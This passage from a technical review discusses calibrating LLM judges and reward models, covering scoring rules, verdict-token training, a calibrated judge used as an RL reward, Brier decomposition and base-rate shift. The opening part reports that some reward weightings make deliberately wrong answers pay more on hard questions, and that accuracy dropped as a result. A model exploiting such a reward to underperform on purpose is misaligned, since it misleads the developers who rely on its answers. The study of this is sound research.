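$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

At k = 1 this equals p², as in RLCR. At k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward on hard questions. In the version of the paragraph task with missing evidence, doubling the weight cut accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest. On one set of math problems accuracy fell to almost zero, while on another it hardly changed. With a weight of 1, accuracy stayed within about two points of the model rewarded only for correctness.

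The logarithmic score with a weight of 1 has the same fault, because a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. A much smaller weight removed the problem in practice.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that are all highest on average when the model states the true probability, but that penalize errors differently. If the true probability is 70%, the Brier score penalizes answers of 60% and 80% equally. Other rewards penalize overstating more than understating, or the reverse. Models trained with these tended to err in the direction that was penalized less, except in one run with many badly formatted outputs. A developer worried about agreement bias could therefore choose a reward that penalizes a judge more for overstating the chance that an answer is right. No one in these studies has tried that on judges.

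### Training the verdict token after a rationale

Some applications need a probability sooner than the model can write out a number. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied the probability of the verdict token in three Qwen3 models. They used multiple-choice questions and decisions about whether a prompt was safe. Supervised training scored only the verdict token, and the model wrote no reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model reasoned first and was rewarded for a correct verdict.

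On the main safety test, the largest model's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.1% with supervised training and 88.8% with reinforcement learning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.173 to 0.039 with supervised training and 0.107 with reinforcement learning. Across all the tests, reinforcement learning was about three points more accurate than supervised training but left the models highly overconfident. Since only the reinforcement-trained models reasoned, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the reasoning.

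In a second experiment, the team replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had reached the opposite verdict. The model switched to that verdict 92% to 100% of the time, still with a probability close to 100%. As with Xu's judge, the model evidently just copied the rationale's conclusion into the verdict token. Before reinforcement learning, at least 94% of sampled outputs already gave the verdict a probability above 99%, so training had few doubtful outputs to reward.

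Yaldiz and colleagues therefore trained the verdict token separately. They pushed its probability toward 100% when the verdict was correct, and pushed the probabilities of all the options toward equality when it was wrong. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12 combinations of model and test, usually with little change in accuracy.

The method is not a proper scoring rule, however. With K options, a verdict that is right with probability p gets an average target of

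$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

For a yes-or-no verdict that is right 70% of the time, the target is 85%, so some overconfidence remains even after perfect training. On the main safety test, the formula predicts that confidence will exceed accuracy by 5 to 6 points, and the measured ECE was 7 to 9 points. The equal target for wrong verdicts keeps the verdict from contradicting the rationale. A number written after the verdict can express more doubt without that conflict.

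### A calibrated judge as the reward

These studies train either the judge or the model that answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses an already calibrated judge to train another model. The paper comes from FuturixAI, which built the judge and so has an interest in good results, even though it released the judge under a license that allows free use. The paper doesn't say whether FuturixAI also sells access.

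The judge has about 26 billion parameters and writes no rationale. It reads a math problem and a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the right answer. The team asks the question with the options in both orders, averages the results to z, and adjusts the average with two constants, a and b:

$$q = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{z}{1-z} + b\right).$$

They fitted the constants to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then trained Qwen3-1.7B with q as the reward. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on a test of 500 math problems.

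| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Verdict-token probability of the judge's base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge worked as well as the answer key. It was also better calibrated than its base model on the answers written during training, with an ECE of 0.074 against 0.141. But each reward had only one training run, and the 1.3-point difference between the models trained with these two judges could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that better calibration produces a better model.

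The training method explains part of this. It samples eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If a judge overrated all eight by 20 points, training would be unchanged. Agreement bias does harm in this setup only if it differs between answers, for instance if the judge overrates wrong answers more than right ones. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was nothing useful to learn from comparing them.

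None of these studies set out to measure agreement bias, and none added a user's opinion to test deference. Li and colleagues measured position bias between two responses, and most of the others had models rate their own answers. The closest figures come from a second experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, on problems that the model usually failed. With a threshold of 50%, the judge accepted 65% of right answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones. Those rates give a sensitivity d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion c of +0.46, so the judge was strict. Yet it gave answers an average 28% probability of being right, when only 17% were. A judge can therefore overestimate the chance that answers are right and still be strict about accepting them.

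### Calibrated but uninformative

Always stating the base rate, the overall share of right answers, gives a judge an ECE of zero, as in the opening section's example of a judge that accepted everything. Splitting the Brier score into parts shows what such a judge lacks. Group the answers by the probability the judge stated. Let w_k be the share of answers in group k, q_k the stated probability, o_k the share that were right, and o the share right overall. Then

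$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (q_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (o_k - o)^2 \;+\; o(1-o).$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second, called *resolution*, measures how well the judge separates answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong. The last term depends only on the set of answers. The split follows from the earlier formula for the average penalty, which gives (q_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k) within each group. The average of o_k(1 − o_k) over all groups equals o(1 − o) minus the resolution.

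When the ten invented verdicts from the opening section are scored this way, the judge's 60% confidence in each of its three rejections counts as a 40% chance that the rejected answer was right.

| Judge | Calibration error | Resolution | Set of answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, 90% and 40% | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.250 | 0.315 |
| Corrected numbers, 57% and 33% | 0 | 0.012 | 0.250 | 0.238 |
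| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With its original probabilities, the judge does worse than one that always states 50%. Correcting the probabilities makes it slightly better, but its resolution is still tiny. A Brier score reward favors improvements in both calibration and resolution, while a reward based on ECE alone favors only calibration. But no reward guarantees that the judge will find the errors, and a judge that can't find them scores best by staying near the base rate.

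Calibration alone doesn't prevent wrong acceptances, because the developer still has to choose a threshold. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the judge should accept only answers with more than a 90% chance of being right. Suppose 92.5% of answers are right. A judge that gives every answer a 92.5% chance is calibrated, but it would accept them all. One with good resolution, meaning that it tends to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, could send its doubtful cases to a person.

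### When the mix of answers changes

A judge calibrated on one set of answers can be badly calibrated on another, even if it recognizes errors equally well. Suppose it learned from a set in which half the answers were valid and now gives an answer a 70% chance. In the feedback study by Jain and colleagues, about 92.5% of comments were valid. If the same evidence appeared there, Bayes' rule would multiply the judge's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

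$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.925/0.075}{0.50/0.50} = 2.33 \times 12.3 = 28.8.$$

Odds of 28.8 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 97%. If the judge had given an answer a 30% chance of being valid, that probability would rise to 84%, and the most likely verdict would change from invalid to valid. After the shift, the judge would rate an answer as more likely wrong than right only if it had originally given it less than a 7.5% chance.

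The same correction in reverse would remove the leniency of the earlier judge that learned mostly from acceptances and then met a balanced set.

The errors in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* fit this pattern. The team fitted its two constants to answers that were right 36% of the time. On the full set of training problems, where the model was usually right more often than that, the judge's probabilities were 4 to 6 points too low on average. On the hard problems, where only 17% of answers were right, they were 11 points too high. Going from 36% to 17% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.36, so a stated 50% should become 27%. This correction changes only b in the team's formula, and a small set of labeled answers is enough to estimate it.

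The correction assumes that right and wrong answers each look the same as before, which can fail when the subject changes. Before adjustment, math answers that the judge scored above 90% were right 87% of the time. Overall, 60% of the code answers were right, compared with 36% of the math answers, and that difference alone should have made high scores more reliable on code. Instead, code answers scored above 90% were right only 74% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a judge misses some failures when it reads code without running it. Refitting the constants on 100 labeled code answers lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.
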